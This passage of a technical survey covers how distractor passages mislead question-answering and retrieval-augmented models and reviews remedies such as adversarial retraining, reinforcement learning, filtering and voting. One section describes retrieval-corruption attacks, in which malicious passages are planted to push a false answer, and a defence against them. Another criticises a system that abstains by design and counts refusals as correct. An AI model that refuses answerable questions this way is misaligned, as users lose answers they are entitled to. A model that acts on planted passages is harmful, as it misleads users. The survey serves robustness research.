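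The researchers also replaced the whole vector at the final position with the one from a clean run, which recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. In Llama they did this at layer 30 of 32, which is close to inserting the clean answer, so the result is little help in finding where the damage begins. The method can't be used in practice either, because it requires a prompt with the distractors already removed.

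The main tests covered only base models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, blocking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit by 0.006 with short unrelated text and lowered it by 0.017 with long text. The method also requires someone to specify which positions hold the context, and it can't distinguish evidence from distractors within it. When a prompt contained both a gold sentence and an unrelated one, blocking attention from 20 intrusion heads to the whole context made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

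## Training models on distractors

A question-answering model may fail on distractors because it cannot tell them from evidence, or because its training never required it to. Retraining can help distinguish these explanations. If the same model resists distractors after training on examples that contain them, it was capable of doing so and the original training data caused the failure. But a model can also improve by learning an incidental feature of the training distractors, such as their position. A convincing result therefore requires testing the model on distractors unlike those in training and checking that its accuracy on ordinary inputs hasn't fallen.

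### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang added AddSent sentences to SQuAD's training paragraphs but skipped the crowdworkers' corrections because of the cost. They trained one BiDAF reader on both the original and altered paragraphs, and another on only the originals. One of their tests, AddSentMod, puts the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The table shows F1 scores.

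| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining the model on distractors doubled its score on AddSent and lowered its score on ordinary paragraphs by only 0.7 points. On AddSentMod, however, its score rose by just 4.9 points. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers common in AddSent.

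Wang and Bansal removed both clues in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor sentence at a random place and picks the fake answer at random from SQuAD's other answers of the same type. They used it to train a stronger version of BiDAF, with altered paragraphs making up 20% of the training data. The table again shows F1 scores.

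| Training data | Original paragraphs | Sentence at the end (AddSent) | Sentence at the start | Sentence at a random place | Sentence at the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained on AddSent lost about 28 points when the distractor sentence moved from the end of the paragraph to the start, and another 5 when the fake answers changed as well, so it had relied mainly on the sentence's position. The model trained on varied examples did about equally well on all four altered tests but lost 1.2 points on ordinary paragraphs.

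Wang and Bansal attribute the original failure to SQuAD, where picking the sentence most like the question usually works. Their result supports this explanation, because the same network rejected most of the misleading sentences after they changed only the training data. The fake answers had the right type and varied from question to question, so the model must have used the surrounding words to reject them.

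Wang and Bansal also tried giving the reader more information by marking every word that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. AddSent often swaps a word for its antonym, and ordinary word vectors capture that relation poorly. The marks improved the score on AddSent by about the same amount with AddSentDiverse (2.0 points) as without it (2.2 points), although Wang and Bansal say they make the reader more robust only in combination with AddSentDiverse. The benefit was clearer on ordinary paragraphs, where the marks brought the retrained reader back up to 84.5.

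All four altered tests use AddSent's near-copies of the question. A model could do well on them by avoiding such sentences, but this would not help with the Arabian Sea article in the gardens example. Training on texts that contain wrong answers isn't always enough, either. BiDAF's training texts on WikiHop were full of type-consistent candidates, yet it was far more accurate when Welbl and colleagues removed the irrelevant documents. And when Jiang and Bansal retrained a model on their fake documents, nearly all of its new wrong answers still overlapped one of those documents.

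### Comparing answers from different paragraphs

Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, found a different fault in how readers learn. A reader trained on one paragraph at a time can search a longer document by scoring each paragraph separately and returning the span with the highest logit. This assumes that a logit of 5 means the same thing in every paragraph, which ordinary training does not ensure. The training objective uses the probability that token a starts the answer:

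P(a) = exp(sₐ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Here s is a token's logit, and the sum covers the tokens of one paragraph. Adding 10 to every logit in the paragraph leaves the probability unchanged, so training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The training data also includes only paragraphs that contain an answer. The reader can therefore succeed by choosing whatever matches the expected answer type, and it never learns to give low scores when nothing fits.

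One question in the study asks how much the initial Apollo lunar module weighed in kilograms. The correct paragraph gives its weight as 15,000 kg. Another paragraph gives the weight of a different module as 5,560 kg, and the reader assigned higher confidence to "5,560" than to "15,000".

For example, suppose the reader gives "15,000" a logit of 4 and "33,300" a logit of 2 in the correct paragraph, and gives "5,560" a logit of 7 and "12,250" a logit of 5 in the other paragraph. Within its own paragraph, "15,000" gets a probability of 88%, so ordinary training would change little. But the reader returns "5,560" because its logit is the highest of the four.

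Shared normalization keeps the same logits but divides by a sum over all the paragraphs sampled from the document:

P(a, p) = exp(sₐₚ) / Σⱼ Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ)

Here p is the paragraph that contains token a, and j runs over the paragraphs. The probability of "15,000" is now only 4%, so training raises its logit and lowers that of "5,560". The reader still processes each paragraph on its own, so it has to learn scores that are comparable across paragraphs.

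To test this, Clark and Gardner joined the paragraphs of each SQuAD article into one document and gave the models increasing numbers of those paragraphs, starting with the ones whose wording best matched the question. F1 for the model without shared normalization began to fall after two paragraphs. With shared normalization, F1 rose to 72.4 at 15 paragraphs and did not fall as more were added.

Given only the correct paragraph, the reader with shared normalization scored 80.2 F1, slightly below the ordinary reader's 80.8. Part of the gap between 72.4 and 80.2 is unavoidable, because about 10% of SQuAD's questions, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", make sense only with their own paragraph.

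The results differed on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with web pages. When every page contained the answer, even the ordinary reader model improved with more text. When the paragraphs came from all the pages found for a question, the ordinary model's score began to fall with more text, and shared normalization again did best.

Clark and Gardner also tried two methods that train on paragraphs without answers. One joins the sampled paragraphs into a single text, and the other lets the model output "no answer" for a paragraph. Both helped, but less than shared normalization did on SQuAD and the full TriviaQA collection. Training on irrelevant text therefore seems to have fixed part of the problem, but less of it than making the paragraphs' scores comparable.

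This explanation doesn't apply to BiDAF on WikiHop, which used one softmax over all the documents, or to language models that read every passage in a single prompt. The irrelevant paragraphs in these tests closely resembled those in training, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle unfamiliar kinds of distractor.

### Fine-tuning language models on retrieved passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues argue in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) that language models handle bad passages poorly because their training did not include retrieved passages. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, or trained it further, on a small set of examples.

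For Natural Questions, they used 1,000 questions with one passage each. The passage was equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a random result from another question. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model without passages and another with only top results. The table shows exact match, in percent.

| Passage in the test | Fine-tuned without passages | Fine-tuned with top results | Fine-tuned with mixed passages |
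|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | – | – |
| Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

When given random passages, the model trained on mixed passages scored almost as well as a fine-tuned model given no passage. Across three datasets, it outscored the model trained on top results by an average of 3.2 points with random passages, but by only 0.4 with low-ranked results, which are closer to hard negatives. Top results sometimes lack the answer too, so both models may have been trained on realistic distractors.

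Low-ranked search results and random passages also cause different errors. Yoran and colleagues examined errors that a Llama model without fine-tuning made on Natural Questions after receiving a passage. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. Training a model to ignore passages on other subjects may therefore not teach it to reject a plausible wrong answer in a passage on the right subject.

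Yoran and colleagues then trained on two multi-hop datasets and tested on two others. On Bamboogle, the model with mixed training scored 43.6 F1 when given random passages, compared with 29.8 for the model trained without passages. With top search results, it scored 64.7, below the 68.0 that the original model scored with four worked examples in its prompt. These scores are imprecise because Bamboogle has only about 120 questions. On Fermi, a set of estimation problems, mixed training had no clear advantage. The resistance to bad passages carried over only partly to new questions, and training may have reduced the benefit of good passages.

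Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question. One training set used ordinary search results, another used reranked results, and a third used the passages with the highest distracting effect, meaning those most likely to make a model attempt an answer. Half of the prompts in the third set contained one relevant passage and four distractors, and the other half contained only distractors. The target was always the correct answer. The table shows percent accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

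| Dataset | No relevant passage: trained on reranked results | No relevant passage: trained on hard distractors | Relevant passage present: trained on reranked results | Relevant passage present: trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.9 | 32.0 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 18.0 | 21.6 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | 58.4 | 68.9 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQA | 30.4 | 36.8 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

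Training on hard distractors raised accuracy by 3.6 to 12.1 points when the prompt contained no relevant passage. When the prompt did contain one, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 3.9 on PopQA, and barely changed on the other two datasets. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B improved on both kinds of prompt on every dataset except Natural Questions.

A model without a relevant passage has to answer from memory. The reported accuracies imply that about 30% of the ordinary search prompts lacked a relevant passage, compared with half of the prompts with hard distractors. The models trained on hard distractors were therefore probably trained more often to answer from memory, which may explain some of their gain. It would also explain the losses, because a model that relies less on its passages will miss some of the evidence in them.

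The gains carried over to three datasets that the models had not trained on. However, the test passages came from the same search systems and passage generator as the training passages, so the models faced new questions with familiar kinds of distractor.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar improvement in a more recent model. The developers gave the model four worked examples with documents that contained the answers, then a new question with documents that did not. Its accuracy was 30% to 40% lower than on the same prompts without documents. Training on question-answering examples with irrelevant context reduced this loss to 10%. The worked examples may have made the test harder, because the answer to each was in its documents.

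### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Fine-tuning gives a model correct answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes several attempts at a question, and the training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's reward R with those of the other attempts at the same question:

advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

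Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts at a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from it.

Huang, Madala and colleagues used this method on Qwen2.5-7B in *RAG-RL* (2025). Each attempt earned five points for a correct answer, up to five for citing the gold passages, and a separate reward for following the required format. It lost two points for every wrong citation, so citing both gold passages and one distractor would earn three citation points instead of five.

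More distractors in training did not always help. One model was trained with the full set of distractors throughout, and another with at most one distractor for each two-hop question in the first half of training and the full set in the second half. On MuSiQue questions with all their distractors, the second model had an answer F1 of 47.2, compared with 40.9 for the first. In a related version that added distractors gradually, shuffling the examples made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from including easy examples, whatever their order. Huang and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to cite passages before it has to search for them among distractors.

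This table shows answer F1 before and after the mixed training, on three multi-hop datasets.

| Dataset | Before, with distractors | Before, gold passages only | After, with distractors | After, gold passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.7 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| MuSiQue | 25.9 | 41.2 | 47.2 | 65.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 48.7 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 75.1 |

Every score rose after training, including those without distractors. But the gap between scores with and without distractors, which measures how much distractors hurt the model, shrank substantially only on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 21.6 to 4.3 points. It stayed at about 7 on HotpotQA and grew from 15.3 to 17.9 on MuSiQue, so on those two datasets the model mainly became better at answering questions in general.

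In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues rewarded only the format, not correct answers or citations. Answer F1 on MuSiQue still rose from 25.9 to about 41, more than two-thirds of the full gain, so much of the improvement may come from presenting answers in the expected form. The tests always included the gold passages and used the same datasets as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a failed search or a new kind of distractor. Huang and colleagues suggest training models to reply "unanswerable" when the evidence is missing.

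Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The training questions came with helpful hints, distractors, both or neither. For reinforcement learning, they tested one reward that depended only on the final answer and another, the rationale-aware reward, that also gave credit when the model copied or paraphrased the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second language model checked this part against the known evidence. The table shows scores on MuSiQue with a hard negative added to each question.

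| Model | No extra training | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered all three scores. Across eleven benchmarks, it lowered the average in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor type. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already had. If so, the result is weak evidence about distractors, because the models may have become worse at everything. It also doesn't contradict the earlier successes with fine-tuning, since Yoran, Amiraz and their colleagues trained their models on the same kind of question they tested them on.

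The evidence reward raised the average above that of the answer reward alone in all nine combinations, often by only a point or two. The reported 55% improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents is a miscalculation, and the individual scores give 25%. On MuSiQue, the two smaller models did better with the answer reward alone. The answer reward alone also recovered about half of what the DeepSeek model had lost to hard negatives on MuSiQue, where it scored 60.0 without distractors.

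Lee and colleagues say the method also improves performance on prompts without distractors, but their main comparison covers only prompts with them. They took their training questions and random documents from different sources than the test material, which makes this a better test of transfer than most. However, they used the same procedure to generate the hard negatives for training and testing, so a model could have learned to recognise the style of the documents it produces.

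### Distractors that change during training

A fixed set of distractors lets a model learn their quirks, as BiDAF did with AddSent. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, avoid this by having one model both write misleading hints and solve problems that contain them. A hint earns a reward equal to the drop in the model's success rate:

reward for a hint = success rate without it − success rate with it

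If the model solves a problem in 80% of attempts without a hint and 30% with one, the hint earns a reward of 0.5, the drop in its success rate. No hint can earn more than 0.1 on a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time without one. The training therefore favours hints that make the model fail problems it can normally solve. As the model learns to resist one kind of hint, that kind earns less and the training favours other kinds. The model also continues to train on problems without hints.

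Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on problems with misleading hints, which raised their scores on clean problems by an average of 7.2 to 10.2 points across seven mathematics benchmarks. Part of this gain must come from practice on the problems themselves, but the researchers report that their method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Hints written by the smallest model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points, so the hints did not work only because of quirks in the model that wrote them.

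These hints steer a model towards a wrong method, so they resemble bad advice more than irrelevant documents. *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems that search several times before answering. Its method alternates between generating passages that lower the model's reward and training the model to answer correctly despite them, moving from easy examples to hard ones.

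## Filtering documents before or while answering

If irrelevant documents cause errors, removing them before the question-answering model processes them should help. BiDAF is much more accurate on WikiHop when given only the gold documents, which suggests how much a perfect selector could improve accuracy. But a real selector has to choose documents without access to the answer, and it sometimes discards one that the model needs.

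Filtering is more likely to remove a needed document when a question is multi-hop, meaning that its answer depends on combining several documents. One WikiHop question asks which administrative area contains the Haunted Castle, a Dutch theme park attraction. Jiang and colleagues trace the answer through three documents. The first places the attraction in the park Efteling, the second places Efteling in the village of Kaatsheuvel, and the third places Kaatsheuvel in the municipality of Loon op Zand. A selector that compares each document with the question would probably rank the third low, because it shares almost no wording with the question even though it contains the answer.

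A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a reader is right 80% of the time with only the gold documents, 55% with the full set, and 10% when a gold document is missing. If a selector removes every distractor and keeps all the gold documents for a fraction r of the questions, the reader's accuracy in percent is

80r + 10(1 − r)

This is higher than 55% only if r is above 64%. The table shows the reader's accuracy, assuming the selector keeps or loses each gold document independently.

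| Chance of keeping each gold document | Two gold documents needed | Three gold documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54.8% | 45.8% |
| 90% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| 95% | 73.2% | 70.0% |

A selector that keeps each of two gold documents 80% of the time provides no gain, even though it removes every distractor. A real selector would also leave in some distractors, which seem to mislead current models most when evidence is missing.

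### Early selectors

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, examined 50 SQuAD questions and found that a single sentence was enough for 92% of the answerable ones. They therefore built a selector that passes only a few sentences to the reader:

1. A recurrent network encodes the question and one sentence, giving each word of the sentence a weighted mix of the question's words.
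2. The selector reduces the question to a single vector, compares it with every word of the sentence, and uses the best match to score whether the sentence answers the question.
3. It keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold, so the number of sentences varies between questions.

The selector's encoder started with the weights of a reader trained on gold sentences. During training, a sentence counted as wrong if the reader could not answer the question from it, even if it contained the answer. Min and colleagues also made the selector's scores comparable across the sentences of a paragraph, much as Clark and Gardner had done across paragraphs.

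On ordinary SQuAD, the selector mainly saved time. It made one reader 3.6 times as fast and lowered its F1 only from 79.9 to 79.8, but it lowered a stronger reader's F1 from 83.1 to 80.6. It was more useful when the reader had to search Wikipedia for the answers to SQuAD questions.

| Text given to the reader | Questions with the answer in the text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 paragraphs (124 sentences) | 76.9% | 41.0 |
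| 5 sentences chosen by word matching | 46.1% | 36.6 |
| About 5 sentences chosen by the selector | 58.9% | 42.3 |
| About 11 sentences chosen by the selector | 64.0% | 42.5 |

The selector lost the answer for 13% to 18% of the questions, but F1 rose slightly because the reader did better on the rest. The reader might also have got some of the affected questions wrong anyway.

The selector's errors can make a question harder. One question asks which theory states that slow geological processes are still occurring. The first sentence of the passage names uniformitarianism, the second begins "This theory states", and the third describes catastrophism as a contrasting theory. The selector kept the second and third sentences, so the reader received the wrong answer, catastrophism, without the correct one, uniformitarianism.

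Scoring sentences separately can also produce several that say the same thing. Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2019), in *Quick and (not so) Dirty*, scored whole sets of sentences instead:

score = R / (1 + O) × (1 + C₁) × (1 + C₂)

R is the average BM25 relevance of the sentences, O is the overlap in wording between them, and C₁ and C₂ measure how many of the words in the proposed answer and the question the sentences cover, with more weight on rare words. The formula favours sentences that complement each other. But the method builds a set of sentences for every proposed answer, so a wrong answer also gets the sentences that best match it.

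They tested the method on MultiRC, a multiple-choice dataset in which a question can have several correct answers. A BERT reader given the whole passage judged every option correctly for 17.0% of the questions. With the best set of three sentences, it did so for 25.2%, although those sets contained only 63.5% of the evidence sentences. However, the paper gives BERT's maximum input as 128 tokens, which is probably too short for many passages, so some of the gain may come from avoiding truncation.

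The system that Jiang and colleagues built for WikiHop in 2019 handles the Haunted Castle problem by searching in stages:

1. It finds the document whose wording best matches the question, then ranks the others by their similarity to that document.
2. A network called the Document Explorer chooses a document, updates a memory vector with what it has read, and uses the new vector to choose the next document. Repeating this several times produces several chains.
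3. The Answer Proposer suggests a candidate from the last document of each chain, taking the earlier ones into account.
4. The Evidence Assembler takes one sentence containing the suggested candidate from each chain, joins these sentences into a short text, and chooses an answer from it.

Ranking the later documents by similarity to the first one helped. The top choice matched a document chain marked by people for 42.9% of the questions, compared with 32.7% when the researchers ranked every document against the question's subject. A small version of the full system answered 64.7% of the development questions correctly, compared with 58.4% for their version of BiDAF. Without the Document Explorer, the learned document selector, the small version scored 62.8%, so the selector accounts for about two points of the 6.3-point gain.

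### How many passages to keep

A simpler approach is to retrieve only as many passages as a question needs. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025), a classifier predicts from the question alone whether it needs two, three or four passages. The researchers tested this on MuSiQue, searching all the passages in its development set. The table shows exact match, in percent, with an ordinary vector search and with a simulated perfect search that always ranks the gold passages first.

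| Number of passages | Vector search | Perfect search |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 14.1 | 48.1 |
| Predicted by the classifier | 12.4 | 53.5 |
| The true number needed | 12.8 | 56.4 |

With a perfect search, dropping the extra passages raised the score by 8.3 points. With a real search, even taking the true number of passages needed did worse than always taking five, because a gold passage ranked fourth was lost. On another dataset, MultiHop-RAG, the classifier did help with a real search, raising the score from 56.7 to 59.4.

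Iratni and colleagues then retrieved five passages with a strong reranker and had a language model choose which to keep, up to the predicted number. This raised exact match on MuSiQue from 17.7 to 19.9, about half of the gain from a perfect choice, which would score 21.6. When the language model also decided how many passages to keep, the score fell to 17.1. Many of MuSiQue's passages are hard distractors for some question, so this test is more realistic than one with random text. However, the researchers did not check how many passages contained a wrong answer of the right type.

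In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each passage's relevance to the question from 0 to 5, then put the highest-rated passages in the same model's prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on CONFLICTS, a set of questions with Google results that may contradict each other.

| Passages in the prompt | Mistral-7B, first results | Mistral-7B, highest rated | Llama-3.1-70B, first results | Llama-3.1-70B, highest rated |
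|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.1 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.4 |
| 10 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The ratings helped most when only three passages fitted in the prompt. With room for ten, all the passages fitted for nearly every question, so the ratings changed little except their order. Mistral did better with almost all the passages (69.2%) than with the three or five it rated best (63.7%). Llama did slightly better with its best five passages than with ten unfiltered ones, but the difference was only about four of the 237 questions. On this dataset, the filter seems to help mainly by getting evidence into a short prompt, with little clear benefit from leaving text out.

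Averaging three ratings, adding a model that checks passages against each other, and voting over several answers all took more computation than rating each passage once, but none reliably improved results. Small rerankers that require no language model did about as well.

Mistral improved most on MuSiQue, where its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 24.0%. However, the unfiltered prompt contained the first five of 20 paragraphs in the dataset's order, not a search ranking. If that order is random, the first five would include both gold paragraphs of a two-hop question only about 5% of the time, so almost any sensible selection would help.

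### When the filter makes the reader's mistakes

Filtering can't help much if the text that misleads the reader model also scores well with the selector. Rerankers have this problem, since the irrelevant passages they rank highest tend to be especially distracting.

In 2018, Min and colleagues tested their sentence selector on AddSent, a set of SQuAD paragraphs with an added misleading sentence. In this test, the selector kept only the sentence it ranked first. The table shows F1 for their two reader models.

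| Reader | Whole paragraph | Sentence chosen by the selector | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+ | 52.6 | 59.7 | 84.2 |
| S-Reader | 57.7 | 58.5 | 82.5 |

The selector's first choice was correct for 91.2% of ordinary SQuAD questions, but here it must often have chosen the added sentence. It recovered less than a quarter of the possible gain for DCN+ and almost none for S-Reader, perhaps because the selector was initialized with S-Reader's weights and so made similar errors. The two readers also had nearly equal scores with the selector, as we would expect if its choice largely determined the answer.

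Lee, Eo and colleagues tested the problem more directly. For each of 500 TriviaQA questions, they mixed up to five evidence passages with five others. In one version, Mistral-7B had written the other five to support a false answer, and in the second version those five came from different questions. Mistral-7B then rated all the passages and answered from the five it rated highest. The table shows percent accuracy.

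| Selection | With passages supporting a false answer | With passages from other questions |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 41.6 | 71.4 |
| Rated for relevance | 47.8 | 78.2 |
| Rated for usefulness | 51.4 | 77.2 |

Rating passages for relevance raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points in both versions, but accuracy with the false passages remained about 30 points lower. One reason is that the instructions reserve the top relevance score for passages that directly support an answer, and a convincing false passage appears to do this. Rejecting it requires detecting that it is false, and Mistral may be no better at this when rating passages than when answering from them.

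The first version uses counterfactual passages, and the second uses random ones, which may contain a wrong answer of the right type, but only by chance. Neither version isolates the effect of distractors that contain such answers. A test in between would use true passages about similar subjects, such as a different dubbed version of the cartoon *One Piece* on the right channel.

### Refusing to answer from a suspicious set

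*Sieve and Sage* combines filtering with abstention (declining to answer). A classifier with 149 million parameters takes the question and five passages together and predicts whether the passages include misleading text. If they do, the system abstains without running the language model, Llama-3-8B. Otherwise, the model either answers or abstains for lack of evidence.

Two of the three kinds of misleading passage in the test contradict the correct answer. The third is altered so that it is about a different subject. For example, the question asks when the United States cut off trade with Cuba, and the altered sentence says that South Korea started importing from Africa in 1987. This third kind is a distractor as this report uses the term, because it is irrelevant to the question but contains the right type of answer, in this case a year.

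The classifier's training examples of misleading text all contradicted the answer, so they included none of this third kind. The classifier detected 63% of the sets with such a passage after extra training on medical exam questions, and 96% after extra training on biomedical research questions instead. Both figures come from fewer than 70 sets, so it is unclear how well the classifier handles distractors of this kind.

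Abstaining is also probably the wrong response to these distractors. On one set of 327 questions, adding one lowered an ordinary language model's accuracy only from 32.4% to 30.0%. Abstaining on all of these questions would give up every correct answer to avoid a small increase in errors.

The paper's main score favors this caution. On questions with Google results, the system scored 79.6%, compared with 10.2% for the untrained language model. But abstaining counted as correct for 175 of the 226 sets, including 126 that also contained the evidence, so a system that always abstained could score 77% if any refusal were accepted. On medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for another system that can abstain. It also attempted slightly fewer of the answerable questions (86% vs. 91%) and got a smaller share of those attempts right (46% vs. 51%).

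The classifier can also help the system answer. When it flags a set of five passages, the system removes each passage in turn, checks the remaining four, and sends a clean set to the language model. This raised accuracy on 113 flagged sets from 24.7% to 86.7%. However, removing one passage can't clean a set that contains two distractors, which may be common in real search results. The system also depends on the number of passages used in training. With three or seven passages instead of five, its main score fell from 79.6% to about 66%.

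### Weighting tokens inside the model

A filter can also reduce the influence of a passage without deleting it. In *ReFilter* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the retrieved text never enters the prompt. A separate encoder turns each of its tokens into a vector, and a gate assigns the token a weight between 0 and 1:

γ = σ(w · [c; h] + a)

Here c is the token's vector, h is the language model's internal state after reading the question, and w and a are learned. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each weight by a learned factor for the token's position, adds up the weighted vectors, and feeds the sum into the model's last layers.

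Unlike softmax weights, these gates don't have to sum to one, so a high weight for "Pakistan" doesn't lower the weight for "India". But the system rescales the combined vector before using it, so a competing answer with a high weight still makes up part of that vector. Unlike switching off attention heads, the gate can in principle treat evidence and distractors differently.

Across four question-answering datasets, Llama-3-8B averaged 30.3 F1 with ordinary retrieval, 33.3 with a gate trained on general data, and 36.9 with a separate gate trained on each dataset. The ordinary system received no such training, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

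The evidence for the gate itself is weaker. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the gate lowered average F1 only from 25.2 to 24.4, and raised F1 on HotpotQA from 20.4 to 23.7. Chen and colleagues also replaced a third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with random medical articles, and *ReFilter* lost the least accuracy of the systems compared. But medical articles rarely contain a plausible answer to a question about a film or a country, so this test provides little evidence of how well *ReFilter* handles wrong answers of the same type as the correct one.

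### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach keeps all the passages but prevents them from influencing one another. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the passages into groups and had a language model answer from each group separately. One version of their system counts the keywords in these answers and gives the most common ones to the model, which then writes a final answer without seeing the passages. Another version combines the model's next-token probabilities across the groups.

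Suppose a model answers a question about the world's highest mountain three times, each time from a different pair of passages, and one of the six passages falsely names Mount Fuji. That passage can change only one of the three answers, so the final answer is still Everest if the other two pairs support it. On a set of news questions, Xiang and colleagues' method scored 71% without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages.

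The method requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones, and the tests used deliberate attacks, not ordinary distractors. A normal search may return one gold passage and several distractors. If the model declined to answer from each distractor, the method would choose the answer from the gold passage, but Amiraz and colleagues found passages that make models attempt an answer almost every time. Giving the model each passage separately could even make this worse, because a model that sees only a distractor has no better candidate to compare it with.

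Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, found that the benefit varies greatly between models. They had each model answer from one passage at a time, then chose the most common answer. The table shows exact match, in percent, when the passages were chosen at random from those retrieved and every answer counted equally.

| Model | Dataset | All passages together | Each passage separately |
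|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CONFLICTS | 13.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 29.8 | 79.6 |
| Mistral-7B | CONFLICTS | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 67.6 | 71.5 |

This study's version of CONFLICTS contains passages with altered facts, so it tests contradictions more than distraction. Qwen3-8B scored 60.8% on it when given all the passages together, but 58.6% when a version of the method that also used relevance scores kept the passages separate.

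The researchers attribute Llama's gains to avoiding confusion between passages. But when both models read all the passages in one prompt, Mistral scored more than twice as high as Llama on the same TriviaQA questions, so Llama may have had some other problem with the combined prompt, such as the form of its answers. The scoring required an exact match, although the paper reports that F1 scores support the same conclusion.

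Neither study includes a multi-hop dataset, where answering from each document separately is least likely to work. A model can't tell from the article on Kaatsheuvel alone that the Haunted Castle is there. Grouping the right documents would solve that problem, but voting could still fail because WikiHop also has chains of documents that lead to wrong candidates.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about a German pumping station. One chain leads to "Upper Harz" and another to "Lower Saxony", but the question asks for an administrative area, and only Lower Saxony is one. Averaging the Answer Proposer's probabilities over all the chains gave 54.6% accuracy, lower than the 59.9% from using only the best chain. Joining a sentence from each chain into one text and choosing the answer from that text raised accuracy to 64.7%.

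## Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models can use their written steps to compare a candidate answer with the question and reject it if it doesn't fit. Agents can also search for better evidence when a passage doesn't fit the question. Either ability could reduce the harm from distractors. But a model that writes down a wrong answer early may base its later steps on it.

### Seven reasoning models on NoisyBench

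In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues present NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. The datasets cover document question answering, reasoning, tool use and behaviours such as social bias. Each question comes in four versions: with nothing added, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with hard negatives. The table shows scores on two of the document datasets, both with multi-hop questions.

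| Model | MuSiQue, nothing added | MuSiQue, random documents | MuSiQue, hard negatives | MultihopRAG, nothing added | MultihopRAG, random documents | MultihopRAG, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
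| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
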